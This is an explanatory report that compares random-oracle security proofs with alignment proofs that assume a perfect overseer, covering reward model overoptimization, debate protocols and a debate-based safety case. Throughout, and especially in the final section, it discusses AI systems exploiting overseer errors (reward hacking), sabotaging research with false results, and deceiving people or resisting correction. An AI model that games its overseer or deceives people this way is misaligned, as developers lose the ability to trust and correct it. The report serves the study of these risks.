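# Optimization pressure on imperfect overseers and the comparison with random-oracle proofs

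## Hash functions, overseers and idealized proofs

Many cryptographic schemes use a hash function, a short public algorithm that turns any piece of data into a scrambled-looking string of fixed size. Nobody knows how to prove much about the hash functions used in practice, so cryptographers often prove a scheme secure with an imaginary, perfectly random function in place of the hash function, then build the scheme with an ordinary hash function.

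People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers want, face a similar gap. Developers train language models on scores from an *overseer*, which may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests, and overseers make mistakes. Researchers can try to prove that training would work with an error-free overseer, and then replace it with the real one. The perfect part in such a proof, whether a random function or an error-free overseer, is an *idealized component*. Replacing it with the real part is *instantiation*.

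### Hash functions

A hash function takes a message of any length and returns a fixed-length string of bits, called the message's hash value. SHA-256, one of the most common, returns 256 bits whether the input is a password or a feature film. The same input always gives the same output. The algorithm has no secret key, so anyone, including an attacker, can run it.

A hash function has more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share an output. Menezes's course slides, *Hash Functions*, illustrate this with a toy function that turns strings of one to four bits into strings of two bits. It has thirty inputs and four outputs, so at least one output must come from eight or more inputs. The strings 00 and 1000 have the same hash value, which makes them a *collision*. The string 1001 has the hash value 01, so it is a *preimage* of 01. Given 1011, the string 10 is a *second preimage*,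 a different input with the same hash value.

With four outputs, anyone can find collisions by hand. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ outputs, and although enormous numbers of collisions still exist, finding one is much harder. *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, lists SHA-256's strength as 256 bits against preimage search and 128 bits against collision search, which means roughly that an attacker needs 2²⁵⁶ steps for the first and 2¹²⁸ for the second. Collisions take fewer steps because the attacker chooses both inputs. Hashing q messages gives about q²/2 pairs, any of which might match, so a match becomes likely once q is near the square root of the number of outputs. Even so, a billion computers, each trying a billion inputs a second, would need about ten trillion years to try 2¹²⁸ inputs.

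These figures assume that nobody finds a method better than blind search. Researchers found one for SHA-1, an older function, which NIST deprecated in 2011 partly for that reason.

Other systems depend on the security of hash functions. Signing a long document directly is slow, so signature schemes sign its hash value instead. Menezes points out that if Alice can find a collision, meaning two documents with the same hash value, she can sign one and later claim to have signed the other. Similarly, a server can store the hash values of its users' passwords instead of the passwords themselves, so a thief who copies the file has to find preimages before the file is useful.

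### The random oracle model

A designer who wants a security proof has to state what the proof assumes about the hash function, and collision resistance is often too weak an assumption. The lecture slides *Random Oracles* give an example that modifies a collision-resistant hash function. If an input begins with a 0 and its second half is all zeros, the modified function returns the first half. For every other input, it returns a 1 followed by the original hash value. The modified function still resists collisions, but if a server pads short passwords with zeros before hashing them, the password file will contain some of those passwords in plaintext.

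Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, proposed treating the hash function as if it had every property a random function has, instead of adding more and more properties to the list. A *random oracle* is an imaginary public function that gives a fresh, uniformly random answer to each new input and repeats its answer to an old one. It works like a clerk who tosses a coin 256 times for each new input, writes the result in an endless ledger and sends it back. When anybody submits the same input again, the clerk looks it up. All parties deal with the same clerk, so they all get the same answers, and none of them can predict an answer without asking.

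The method then has four steps:

1. Define what security means in a world where everyone, the attacker included, can query the same random oracle.
2. Design an efficient scheme for that world.
3. Prove that the scheme meets the definition.
4. Replace every query to the oracle with a computation of a real hash function.

Passwords show why the third step is useful. Suppose an attacker has stolen the hash value of one password. If the hash function is a random oracle, that value is the result of coin tosses independent of the password, and the attacker can learn from it only by submitting guesses to the oracle and checking whether the answer matches. From a wrong guess, the attacker learns only that the guess was wrong. The slides take their numbers from a 2009 breach that exposed 32 million passwords from the website RockYou. The guess "123456" would be right 0.89% of the time, and in the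 ideal case, having the hash value does not improve those odds before the attacker makes the query.

The same reasoning bounds the attacker's chance of finding a preimage. Each new query hits a given 256-bit value with probability 1/2²⁵⁶, so the chance of success after q queries is at most q/2²⁵⁶. Bellare and Rogaway expected typical theorems in the model to look like this, with the attacker's advantage stated in terms of the number of queries.

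Popular signature schemes use a function f that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and then reverses f on the hash value. Collision resistance alone does not make this safe. With RSA, the best-known f, multiplying two signatures gives a valid signature for the product of the two hash values. An attacker who found three messages where the third hash value is the product of the first two could use honest signatures on the first two to forge one on the third, without finding a collision. If the hash function is a random oracle, an attacker could find such messages only by luck. The hash value of each new message is a fresh random number, so forging a signature on it means reversing f at a random point, which the designer assumes is infeasible. Bellare and Rogaway proved that the scheme is secure in this model even against an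 attacker who can first get signatures on other messages of their choice.

All of this holds in the imaginary world. The fourth step, the instantiation, has no proof behind it. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledged this, calling the step "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience". A real hash function has a short description, and a random function on inputs of any substantial length does not, so a real hash function cannot be a random function. They also required the scheme and the problem it solves to be "independent" of the hash function that replaces the oracle, though they left the notion of independence informal. Without that condition, it is easy to build strange schemes that are secure with the oracle and fail with the real function.

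### Training a language model on an overseer's scores

A language model takes a prompt and assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and so to whole responses. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, and training changes that rule.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard training sequence. Developers first train the model to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, then train it further on good responses written by people. The resulting base policy follows instructions fairly well but still gives unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. Writing ideal answers to every kind of prompt would be expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is often no single ideal answer. Comparing two answers is much easier, so developers next collect comparisons.

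One comparison in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to different language models. A participant asked who the South African president is. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4's was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, with the caveat that such positions can change. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. PRISM also includes ratings and details about the participants, but the standard training method uses only the choice between the two answers, which does not show whether the reason was the name, the caveat or the politer style.

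Developers use many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*. This is usually another language model, with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and response. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

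Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

The reward model can then score any response to any prompt in a fraction of a second, including kinds of response that no person has compared. Developers use these scores in two main ways.

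*Best-of-n* is the simpler method. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With n = 1, this is the base policy. The policy itself doesn't change, but each answer takes n times as much compute to produce.

*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy. The policy produces responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, for a long time usually proximal policy optimization, then shifts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The new policy produces the next batch. After many rounds, it may produce responses the base policy would almost never have produced. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit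 the reward model's weaknesses.

A reward model fitted to human choices is only one kind of overseer. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a language model compares responses in place of a person, and a written list of principles guides the training. For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic checkers. These compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests, then return a 1 or a 0. Liu and colleagues note that such rewards are less noisy than human preferences but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

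In all these cases, the *proxy reward* is the score that training uses, and the *gold reward* is the score that represents what the designers want. For a real product, the gold reward can't be measured. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as a never-observed quantity that encodes human preferences, and the proxy as a stand-in calibrated on a finite number of comparisons.

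This makes the gap between the two hard to study, since measuring it properly would take many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the problem with a synthetic set-up that treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. That model replaced the human annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels and used them as proxies. They could select responses by the proxy and then check the gold reward.

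The design is still in use at a larger scale. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and as many as 300,000 comparisons drawn from responses to 1,000 prompts. The gold reward is itself a model's output and an imperfect measure of what people want. But the experiments do show what happens when one optimizes an imperfect copy of a known standard, which is the part of the problem relevant here.

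### The two cases side by side

An idealized proof about training can be very short. If the overseer is perfect, meaning that the proxy reward equals the gold reward, best-of-n returns the best response among those drawn. Raising n cannot lower the expected gold reward, because adding candidates to a set cannot lower its maximum.

The guarantee no longer holds when a real reward model replaces the perfect overseer, because the response with the highest proxy reward may have a poor gold reward. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated responses, which reward models score highly and people judge poorly. Someone reasoning like a cryptographer would add that any such failure must come from a difference between the real overseer and the perfect one, an inference called the localization argument in this report.

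| | Cryptographic scheme | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized component | A random oracle | An overseer without errors |
| Real component | A hash function such as SHA-256 | A human, a reward model, a judge model or a set of tests |
| Who searches for scheme-breaking or high-scoring inputs | An attacker | The developers' own procedure, best-of-n or reinforcement learning |
| What counts as failure | The attacker forges a signature, recovers a password or otherwise breaks the scheme | The selected outputs have a high proxy reward and a low gold reward |

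How much can developers learn about training with an imperfect overseer from a proof about a perfect one? Does the cryptographers' reasoning still hold when training itself searches for outputs that the overseer scores too highly?

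## What an idealized proof says about where failures come from

If someone breaks a scheme that has a security proof in the random oracle model, cryptographers will suspect the hash function first. They reason that if a system is provably safe with an idealized component, any real failure must exploit a difference between the real component and the ideal one. This localization argument is valid, but people often draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support. Going through one proof in detail makes it easier to see what the argument does establish.

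### The proof for full domain hash signatures

In the signature scheme from the previous section, the signer hashes a message and applies the inverse of a function f to the hash value. Cryptographers call this scheme *full domain hash* because the hash values have to cover the whole range of numbers that f works on. For RSA with 2,048-bit numbers, the hash values are about 2,048 bits long.

The theorem is that nobody can feasibly forge signatures if the hash function is a random oracle and f is infeasible to reverse. Stinson, in *The Random Oracle Model*, uses it as a typical example of what people prove in the model. The proof starts from an imagined forger and turns it into a program, the inverter, that reverses f. The inverter receives a random number y and has to find the x for which f(x) = y. It runs the forger and plays the part of both the oracle and the signer:

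1. The forger will ask for the hash values of up to q messages. The inverter picks one of these queries at random.
2. For every other message, the inverter chooses a random x and returns f(x) as the hash value. To the forger, these values look exactly like a random oracle's answers.
3. If the forger wants a signature on one of those messages, the inverter returns the x it chose, which is the correct signature.
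4. For the picked message, the inverter returns y as the hash value.
5. If the forger then forges a signature on the picked message, that signature is the x the inverter was looking for.

The guess in step 1 is right about one time in q, so a forger that succeeds with probability ε gives an inverter that succeeds with probability about ε/q. If no program can invert f that often, the forger cannot exist.

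Steps 2 and 4 work only because the inverter makes up the hash values. With a real hash function the forger would compute them itself, and the inverter could not slip in y. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the real scheme, and getting from one to the other takes a further argument:

1. With a random oracle, nobody can feasibly forge a signature.
2. The real scheme differs from the ideal one only in its hash function.
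3. Somebody has forged a signature in the real scheme.
4. Therefore, the forgery exploited a difference between the hash function and a random oracle.

The conclusion follows because an attacker who exploited no difference between the hash function and the oracle would have done equally well against the oracle. But the premises can fail. If somebody finds a fast way to factor large numbers, RSA signatures can be forged no matter how good the hash function is. The proof might contain a mistake. The real scheme also always differs from the ideal one in more than its hash function, because it runs on a physical computer and thieves can copy keys. An engineer has to rule out all of these causes before blaming the hash function.

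Stinson suggests reading such a theorem as an assumption about the attacker, since it would be false as an assumption about the hash function. The proof rules out every "hash-generic" attack, meaning one that treats the hash function as random whether or not it is. Leurent and Nguyen (2009), in *How Risky Is the Random-Oracle Model?*, connect this to how the proof works, noting that a real attack has to exploit some property of the hash function that the simulated oracle (steps 2 and 4 above) lacks. Cryptographers still teach it this way. Block (2026), in a graduate lecture, describes these proofs as a guide to attacks that don't depend on specific properties of the real function.

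Stinson's comparison with discrete logarithms shows how little an idealized proof settles about practice. The discrete logarithm problem is to find x given g and gˣ in some finite group. Shoup proved that a generic algorithm, one that treats the group's elements as meaningless labels, needs about √n steps in a group of n elements. For numbers modulo a prime, a method called index calculus is much faster because it uses the structure of the numbers. For well-chosen elliptic curves, no known method is better than the generic ones. The theorem holds in both cases, so cryptographers could only tell them apart by looking for shortcuts.

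### Location, difficulty and damage

"Any break must come from the hash function" sounds reassuring, and the reassurance mixes up three claims:

- The *location claim*: failures come only from the component's defects.
- The *difficulty claim*: those defects are hard to find.
- The *damage claim*: finding one does limited harm.

The theorem supports only the location claim. The proof above doesn't involve SHA-256, so it can't imply anything about how long it would take to find a defect in SHA-256. It also bounds the attacker's success only when the hash function has no defects, so it leaves open how much an attacker would gain from one. Cryptographers have examples of each claim failing, including, in a sense, the location claim.

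*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) constructs signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. These schemes disprove what the paper describes as a common belief, that an attack on a scheme with a random-oracle proof must use some specific flaw in the chosen hash function.

The construction starts from a secure signature scheme and adds a trap. Before signing a message, the signer runs the message as a program, with the message as its own input. If the output equals the message's hash value, the signer reveals the secret key. With a random oracle, the trap never goes off in practice, because the program's output is fixed and a random hash value has almost no chance of matching it. With a real hash function, an attacker can ask for a signature on the function's own code. Running that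 code produces the message's hash value, so the signer reveals the key.

The remaining technical problem is that a message might contain a program that runs for an extremely long time, and an honest signer has to finish quickly. Canetti and colleagues solved this by having the attacker attach a short proof, of a kind invented by Micali, that the program produces the right value. The signer checks the proof instead of running the program.

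No competent designer would build this scheme, and Canetti and colleagues did not suggest that schemes in actual use had the same problem. It is still literally true here that the attack exploits a difference between the real function and a random oracle, but the example makes that claim less useful. The difference is that the real function has a short description, as every usable hash function does. A better hash function therefore doesn't help, and the designer has to fix the scheme. Canetti and colleagues traced the mistaken belief that it would help to the assumption that an attacker can only run a function's code on inputs, when an attacker can also use the code itself as an input.

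MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, is a counterexample to the difficulty claim. It processes a message block by block. At each step it encrypts its current 128-bit state, using the block as the key, and adds the old state to the result. Black, Rogaway and Shrimpton proved in 2002 that functions of this form resist collisions if the cipher inside is ideal, meaning that each key gives an independent random permutation. With 128-bit values, an attacker would then need around 2⁶⁴ steps to find a collision. A laptop can now find MD5 collisions in seconds. The theorem is still true, so the flaw must be in MD5's cipher. But anyone who used the theorem to estimate the attacker's workload would have been wrong by a factor of many billions.

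A similar problem arises with full domain hash, which needs longer outputs than standard hash functions give, so designers have to build longer ones. Bellare and Rogaway warned that functions like MD5 don't by themselves make good replacements for a random oracle, and they proposed modified constructions. Leurent and Nguyen later found that for one of these constructions, with 1,024-bit outputs, an attacker can find preimages in fewer than 2³⁰ steps, where a random oracle would require about 2¹⁰²⁴. An attacker who can find preimages can easily forge a signature by picking any number x, computing f(x), and finding a message with that hash value. Then x is a valid signature on that message.

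Leurent and Nguyen illustrate the damage claim with an identity-based encryption scheme that Boneh, Gentry and Hamburg published in 2007. In identity-based encryption, a person's email address serves as their public key, and a central authority with a master key issues the matching private keys. In this scheme, the master key is the factorization of a large number N, and a user's private key is essentially a square root, modulo N, of the hash value of their address. Each hash value has four square roots, and the authority picks one pseudorandomly for each address.

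Suppose somebody finds two addresses with the same hash value and requests both private keys. They get two square roots of the same number. Half the time, these differ by more than a sign, which is enough to factor N. For example, with N = 77, both 2 and 9 are square roots of 4, since 81 = 77 + 4, and their difference is 7, a factor of 77. A single collision can therefore expose every user's private key.

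A small change fixes this. If the choice of root depends on the hash value instead of the address, colliding addresses get the same root and the attacker learns nothing new. The same security proof covers both versions, because collisions practically never happen with a random oracle, so the two versions behave identically. In full domain hash, a collision lets an attacker reuse a signature on one message for one other message. All of these schemes have random-oracle proofs, but the damage from a single collision ranges from one forged signature to the loss of the whole system, and a designer couldn't tell from the proofs which case applies.

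### Why cryptographers use the model anyway

Bellare and Rogaway knew that the proof doesn't carry over to the real scheme. They held that it still gives substantial assurance, and that the method, properly carried out, leads to secure and efficient protocols. Stinson noted in its support that nobody had broken a practical protocol with such a proof when it used a "good" hash function such as SHA-1. Researchers have since found collisions in SHA-1, so a hash function judged "good" can later turn out to be weak.

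Koblitz and Menezes (2015) offered the most forceful defence in *The Random Oracle Model: A Twenty-Year Retrospective*, arguing that after two decades there was still no evidence that a protocol has a real-world weakness because its proof needs a random oracle. They also described cases where designers changed a protocol to avoid random oracles and introduced weaknesses that the original did not have. Block makes the more modest point that replacing the oracle with a hash function takes a leap of faith, but so does assuming that no efficient factoring algorithm exists.

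Canetti and colleagues could not agree on what their result meant for practice, so they published three separate conclusions. Canetti considered the model a bad abstraction, partly because someone who breaks the real scheme need not have learned to reverse f, so the proofs lose their link to well-studied problems. Goldreich accepted it as a sanity check for discarding bad designs, but advised researchers to leave such proofs out of their papers for now because readers inferred too much from them. Halevi wanted standards built on schemes with such proofs, reasoning that the proofs eliminate the attacks that are usually easiest to find, so any that remain may be harder to find and take longer.

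Halevi's suggestion is the most plausible form of the difficulty claim. Like the case made by Koblitz and Menezes, it rests on experience with attacks. That experience is real evidence, but only about hash functions that specialists designed to look random and other specialists spent years attacking in public. Anyone making the difficulty claim about a different component needs experience with attacks on that component.

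### Debate proofs with an idealized judge

In alignment, the overseer takes the place of the hash function. The best-of-n proof in the previous section fits the pattern but is nearly trivial. Researchers have proved more substantial theorems about *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a human judge decides who is right. Debate is meant to let people supervise work that is too long or complicated to check directly.

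*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of a language model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, but having experts read every draft during training would be far too expensive. The paper describes the task as a long series of instructions, some of which call for human judgment, and represents that judgment as an oracle, a function that takes a question and returns yes or no.

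In one debate protocol, debater A writes out every step of the work, debater B names one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. An honest B can win by pointing to a real mistake, but if A made none, every accusation fails. Each debate needs only a constant number of human judgments, however long the work is, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

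The theorem assumes a lot about the judge. The oracle's answers are right by definition, because the "correct" result is whatever the instructions produce when the oracle answers the questions. The debaters can also consult the oracle, which amounts to assuming that each can predict how a human would answer any question.

A second theorem allows a noisy judge. Each question has a fixed probability of getting a yes, as if the judge were picked at random from a pool of raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on caffeine and learning. Debater A decides to exclude a study and estimates that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, a sample of raters looks at the study, and A wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

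This theorem requires that the final result not be too sensitive to the oracle's answers. If changing the oracle moves the probability of a yes by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ, for some constant K. With K = 2, a judge who is off by at most 5 percentage points on every question shifts that probability by less than 10 points. But the bound depends on the judge's largest error on any question. If a judge is perfect on a million questions and off by 90 points on one, the bound is 180 points, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 100 points.

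The theorem therefore still holds when raters disagree or make small errors spread over all questions, but not when the judge is badly wrong about a few things. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible and that a reward model trained to imitate it is likely to be flawed too. They leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that gives wrong answers on some subset of questions.

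A less obvious problem is that these theorems also hold for a mistaken oracle. If a fallible judge's answers define the oracle, the mathematics stays correct, but "correct result" now means the result that this judge's answers imply. This matters most in the version of the protocol where A has to come up with the argument as well as the answer, because a claim then counts as true if the oracle would accept every step of at least one argument for it. That definition is sensible for a perfect judge, but with a fallible judge it also counts a false claim as true if there is a persuasive enough argument for it.

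### Debaters who cannot find the flaw

The 2023 protocol requires A to write everything out. In a shorter, recursive kind of debate, A splits a claim into subclaims, B challenges one, A splits that one further, and so on. A dishonest A can win this kind of debate by obfuscation. Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A splits the claim into many subclaims, each stating that the number has no factors in a certain interval. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of the subclaims is false, but B would have to factor the number to find out which one.

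*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's job from finding the flaw to assigning probabilities to the subclaims. A earns a reward by choosing a subclaim and correctly predicting whether B's probability for it is too high or too low. If there are q intervals and B doesn't know which one contains the factor, B gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. A doesn't know either, so A can't profit. They repeat this process on smaller and smaller subclaims, and human judgment decides the last round.

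They prove that a dishonest A can't do well on average against an estimator with somewhat more computing power. To do well, an honest A must know the answers to the subclaims, and its argument must be stable. Stable means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some modest ρ. For example, suppose A claims that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. If both conditions hold for nearly all questions and training reaches the right equilibrium, A answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a target error rate that the designers set.

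Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when human judgments are fuzzy, but in the theorem it limits the effect of B's errors, not the judge's. The judge in the last round is an oracle that returns the true answer, and the theorem has no term for the judge being wrong. It also assumes that every question has an acceptable proof of yes or an acceptable proof of no, and never both. A judge who makes mistakes might accept arguments on both sides of a question, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to that question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic errors in human input as a problem for future protocols. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) changes a different part of the set-up, studying protocols with a single prover instead of two debaters, still for computations that consult an oracle.

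### The localization argument for a judge

Much like the cryptographic proofs, the debate theorems show where a failure comes from. If training by debate produces a system that gives wrong answers, and all the other assumptions hold, the judge must have erred somewhere. In Stinson's terms, the theorems rule out every winning strategy that would also work against a judge who is always right.

"All the other assumptions" covers more here than it does for signatures, so a developer who sees a bad answer can't assume the judge caused it. Training might fail to reach the equilibrium. The debaters might not know the answers to their own subclaims, or every argument they can find might be unstable. The questions the system faces in use might differ from those in training. The proof itself can also be wrong. An early version of the 2025 paper defined stability in a way that introduced an error into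 its main theorem, and three researchers who found and fixed the error joined the July 2026 revision as coauthors.

The debate theorems are no more informative than the random-oracle proofs about how hard failures are to find. They don't bound the effort a debater needs to find a question that the judge gets wrong, because the judge in the theorems makes no mistakes.

The damage claim looks worse. The 2023 protocol is efficient because it sends the judge only one step of a possibly enormous piece of work. If the judge gets that step wrong, the verdict on the whole piece is wrong. In the contract example, a judge who misreads one clause approves the contract. The 2025 guarantee is an average over questions, so it allows a small share of wrong answers and does not limit how harmful each one is.

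Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have tried to deal with damage separately. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The system in this case does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate implies being mostly honest, the system stays honest during deployment, and the deployment can tolerate some errors.

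The judge matters most for the second of these. Winning debates implies honesty only if the judge usually rewards honesty, and the sketch has no theorem of its own establishing how often the judge may be wrong. It relies instead on the word "mostly" and the claim about tolerating errors. That claim concerns the damage errors would do, and developers have to support it with facts about the deployment, such as whether one false research result could lead to disaster or whether colleagues would catch it first. Buhl and colleagues judge that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

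*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes this kind of work from the standpoint of older safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out what could cause harm and how to reduce it. It argues that alignment researchers tend to use a safety case to justify a system that already exists, and pay too little attention to hazards and how to mitigate them. The criticism applies well to the localization argument, because a developer who knows that any failure must come through the judge still has to find out which of the judge's mistakes would matter, how a system might come across them, and what would happen next.

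## The objection that training searches for the overseer's errors

The main objection to using the localization argument in AI is that training leads the system to the overseer's mistakes. If so, developers can't assume that failures will be rare just because any failure must come through those mistakes. Suppose an overseer correctly gives one answer a 4 but mistakenly gives another a 5 when it deserves a 2. Best-of-n returns the answer with the 5, and reinforcement learning makes answers like it more common. Both methods use only the score, so a mistaken 5 has the same effect as a deserved one.

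### The argument in four premises

1. The systems built on a hash function do not search it for flaws, but training searches the overseer for flaws.
2. Search turns rare errors into typical outcomes.
3. Real overseers have errors that search finds and that do harm.
4. Nothing in ordinary training limits the search or repairs the overseer in time.

Therefore, developers learn little about the remaining risk from a proof about an ideal overseer.

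A server that signs software updates hashes whatever file it receives, without comparing thousands of files to find the one that brings the hash function closest to failing. The hash function is a *passive component*, meaning that it is fixed in advance and the system's construction does not search it for flaws. Outsiders do search hash functions for flaws, so premise 1 covers only the systems built on them.

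This objection is compatible with the entire location claim. Premise 2 challenges the difficulty claim, and premise 3 challenges both the difficulty and damage claims. Premise 1 explains why cryptographers' good record with random-oracle proofs might not carry over, since no system was trained against the components they used. Without premise 4, developers could accept the first three premises and simply stop training early, or correct the overseer whenever the policy found a new mistake.

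### Optimization without an adversary

The parts of this argument come from several writers, most of whom were not discussing random oracles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out much of it in a dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In it, Coral, a computer security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is harder to write than software that merely works. Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may still be able to find one.

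Amber concludes that the difficulty is facing a clever opponent. Coral says this is almost right, but that the optimization matters more than the adversary, because any force that selects for bad inputs will produce them, whether or not anyone intends harm. She also says that a program with no bad inputs is safe from even the cleverest attacker, so premise 2 is a threat only if the overseer has errors to find.

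Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) made the claim more general. Fewer than one in ten thousand random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is greater than 4, but a million such numbers will typically include dozens that are, so the largest almost certainly exceeds 4. Garrabrant stressed that he did not mean only adversarial optimization: "any optimization at all messes with small probabilities and errors drastically." That includes best-of-n, which only sorts a list.

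Another of Garrabrant's examples shows how strong selection magnifies the effect of a tiny mistake in the target. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from 0.499, it will be near 0 about as often as near 1, and changing the target to 0.501 makes almost no difference. With ten thousand numbers, the one farthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, and changing the target to 0.501 almost certainly gives you a number close to 0 instead.

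The error in the example would do little harm. If the designers wanted a number as far as possible from 0.501 and the overseer measured distance from 0.499, strong selection would give them a number at the wrong end of the range, but they would lose only about 0.002 by their own standard. An overseer that is slightly wrong everywhere can completely change which output is selected without doing much harm. The overseer has to be badly wrong somewhere to cause serious harm, so premise 2 depends heavily on premise 3.

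Garrabrant concluded from this that alignment researchers should aim for a mathematician's precision, though not for certainty, which he considered an impossibly high standard. People trying to deflect an asteroid can accept a 99.99% chance of success, but a strong optimizer may select exactly the cases in the other 0.01%. An idealized proof is that precise about everything except the overseer, and the objection is that the danger lies in the overseer.

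Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset*, an article on the reference site Arbital, argues that a system that strongly optimizes some criterion produces many of the same failures as an intelligent attacker. This holds even though, unlike in cryptography, there is no adversary if all goes well. Anyone who predicts that maximizing a score will give a certain result is implicitly claiming that every other possible result scores lower. This resembles a cryptographer's claim that every possible attack will fail, and it is much harder to establish than an engineer's claim that one particular bridge will stand.

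One of Arbital's examples comes from a talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI motivated to get better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Both activities reveal patterns that make data easier to compress. But the system could score far higher by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and would then compress to almost nothing. The example involves no attacker, but the score has a higher maximum than its author noticed.

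Yudkowsky's advice to designers bears on premise 4. In the dialogue, Amber suggests protecting a password file by encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else, which works only if nobody finds the key. Coral prefers to store only hashes of the passwords, so there is no key to hide. Yudkowsky applied the same principle to AI, advising designers never to run a search that will hurt them if it finds something. Training against an overseer with serious errors looks like such a search, since it is safe only if it doesn't find those errors.

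### Wei Dai's question to Christiano

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human comparisons, described how he does alignment research. He proposes a training algorithm, looks for a plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives people and resists correction, and changes the algorithm to rule that story out. He compared this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security.

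Wei Dai, known for early work on digital money and a widely used cryptography library, asked Christiano why the comparison had not made him much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Wei Dai. Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where security analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. He thought that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system quite easily, and that systems fail mostly because people don't give security enough priority. He also doubted the comparison because alignment seemed to him to be more about not creating an adversary than about defending against one, and it was unclear whether the two problems behave alike.

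Wei Dai also asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs" before letting a system become potentially superintelligent. Christiano said he would want proofs of whichever key properties can be proved. He said developers should also, among other things, test the system on hostile inputs and deliberately make the training procedure as bad as possible within the conditions under which their safety arguments are supposed to hold. He did not expect security proofs to be comprehensive either, and mentioned that he had written proofs that exclude large classes of attacks without trying to cover them all.

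In the same essay, Christiano considered it fairly likely that plain human feedback would eventually lead to *reward hacking*, where a system earns high scores in ways its designers did not intend. He ruled it out as a method for the worst case. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible story of how it leads to disaster at 25–50%. His reply therefore disputes premise 4. He accepts that ordinary training lacks the necessary safeguards, but thinks researchers may be able to replace it with something better.

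Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's tone. Christiano had called deliberate deception by an AI an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", and explained that if his own code were searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would assume he had made an avoidable mistake, as with insecure software. Yudkowsky answered that a failure can hardly be strange if it happens by default and nobody can yet write the code that avoids it. They seem to agree about the methods available in 2021. They mainly disagree about how hard it will be to find better ones, and the comparison with cryptography doesn't settle that.

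### Pope on training without an attacker

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, argued in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. He pointed out that most fields are unlike computer security, and that machine learning has produced many results that surprised people inside and outside the field. He thought machine learning was more like raising children, which he said nobody would recommend doing with a security mindset.

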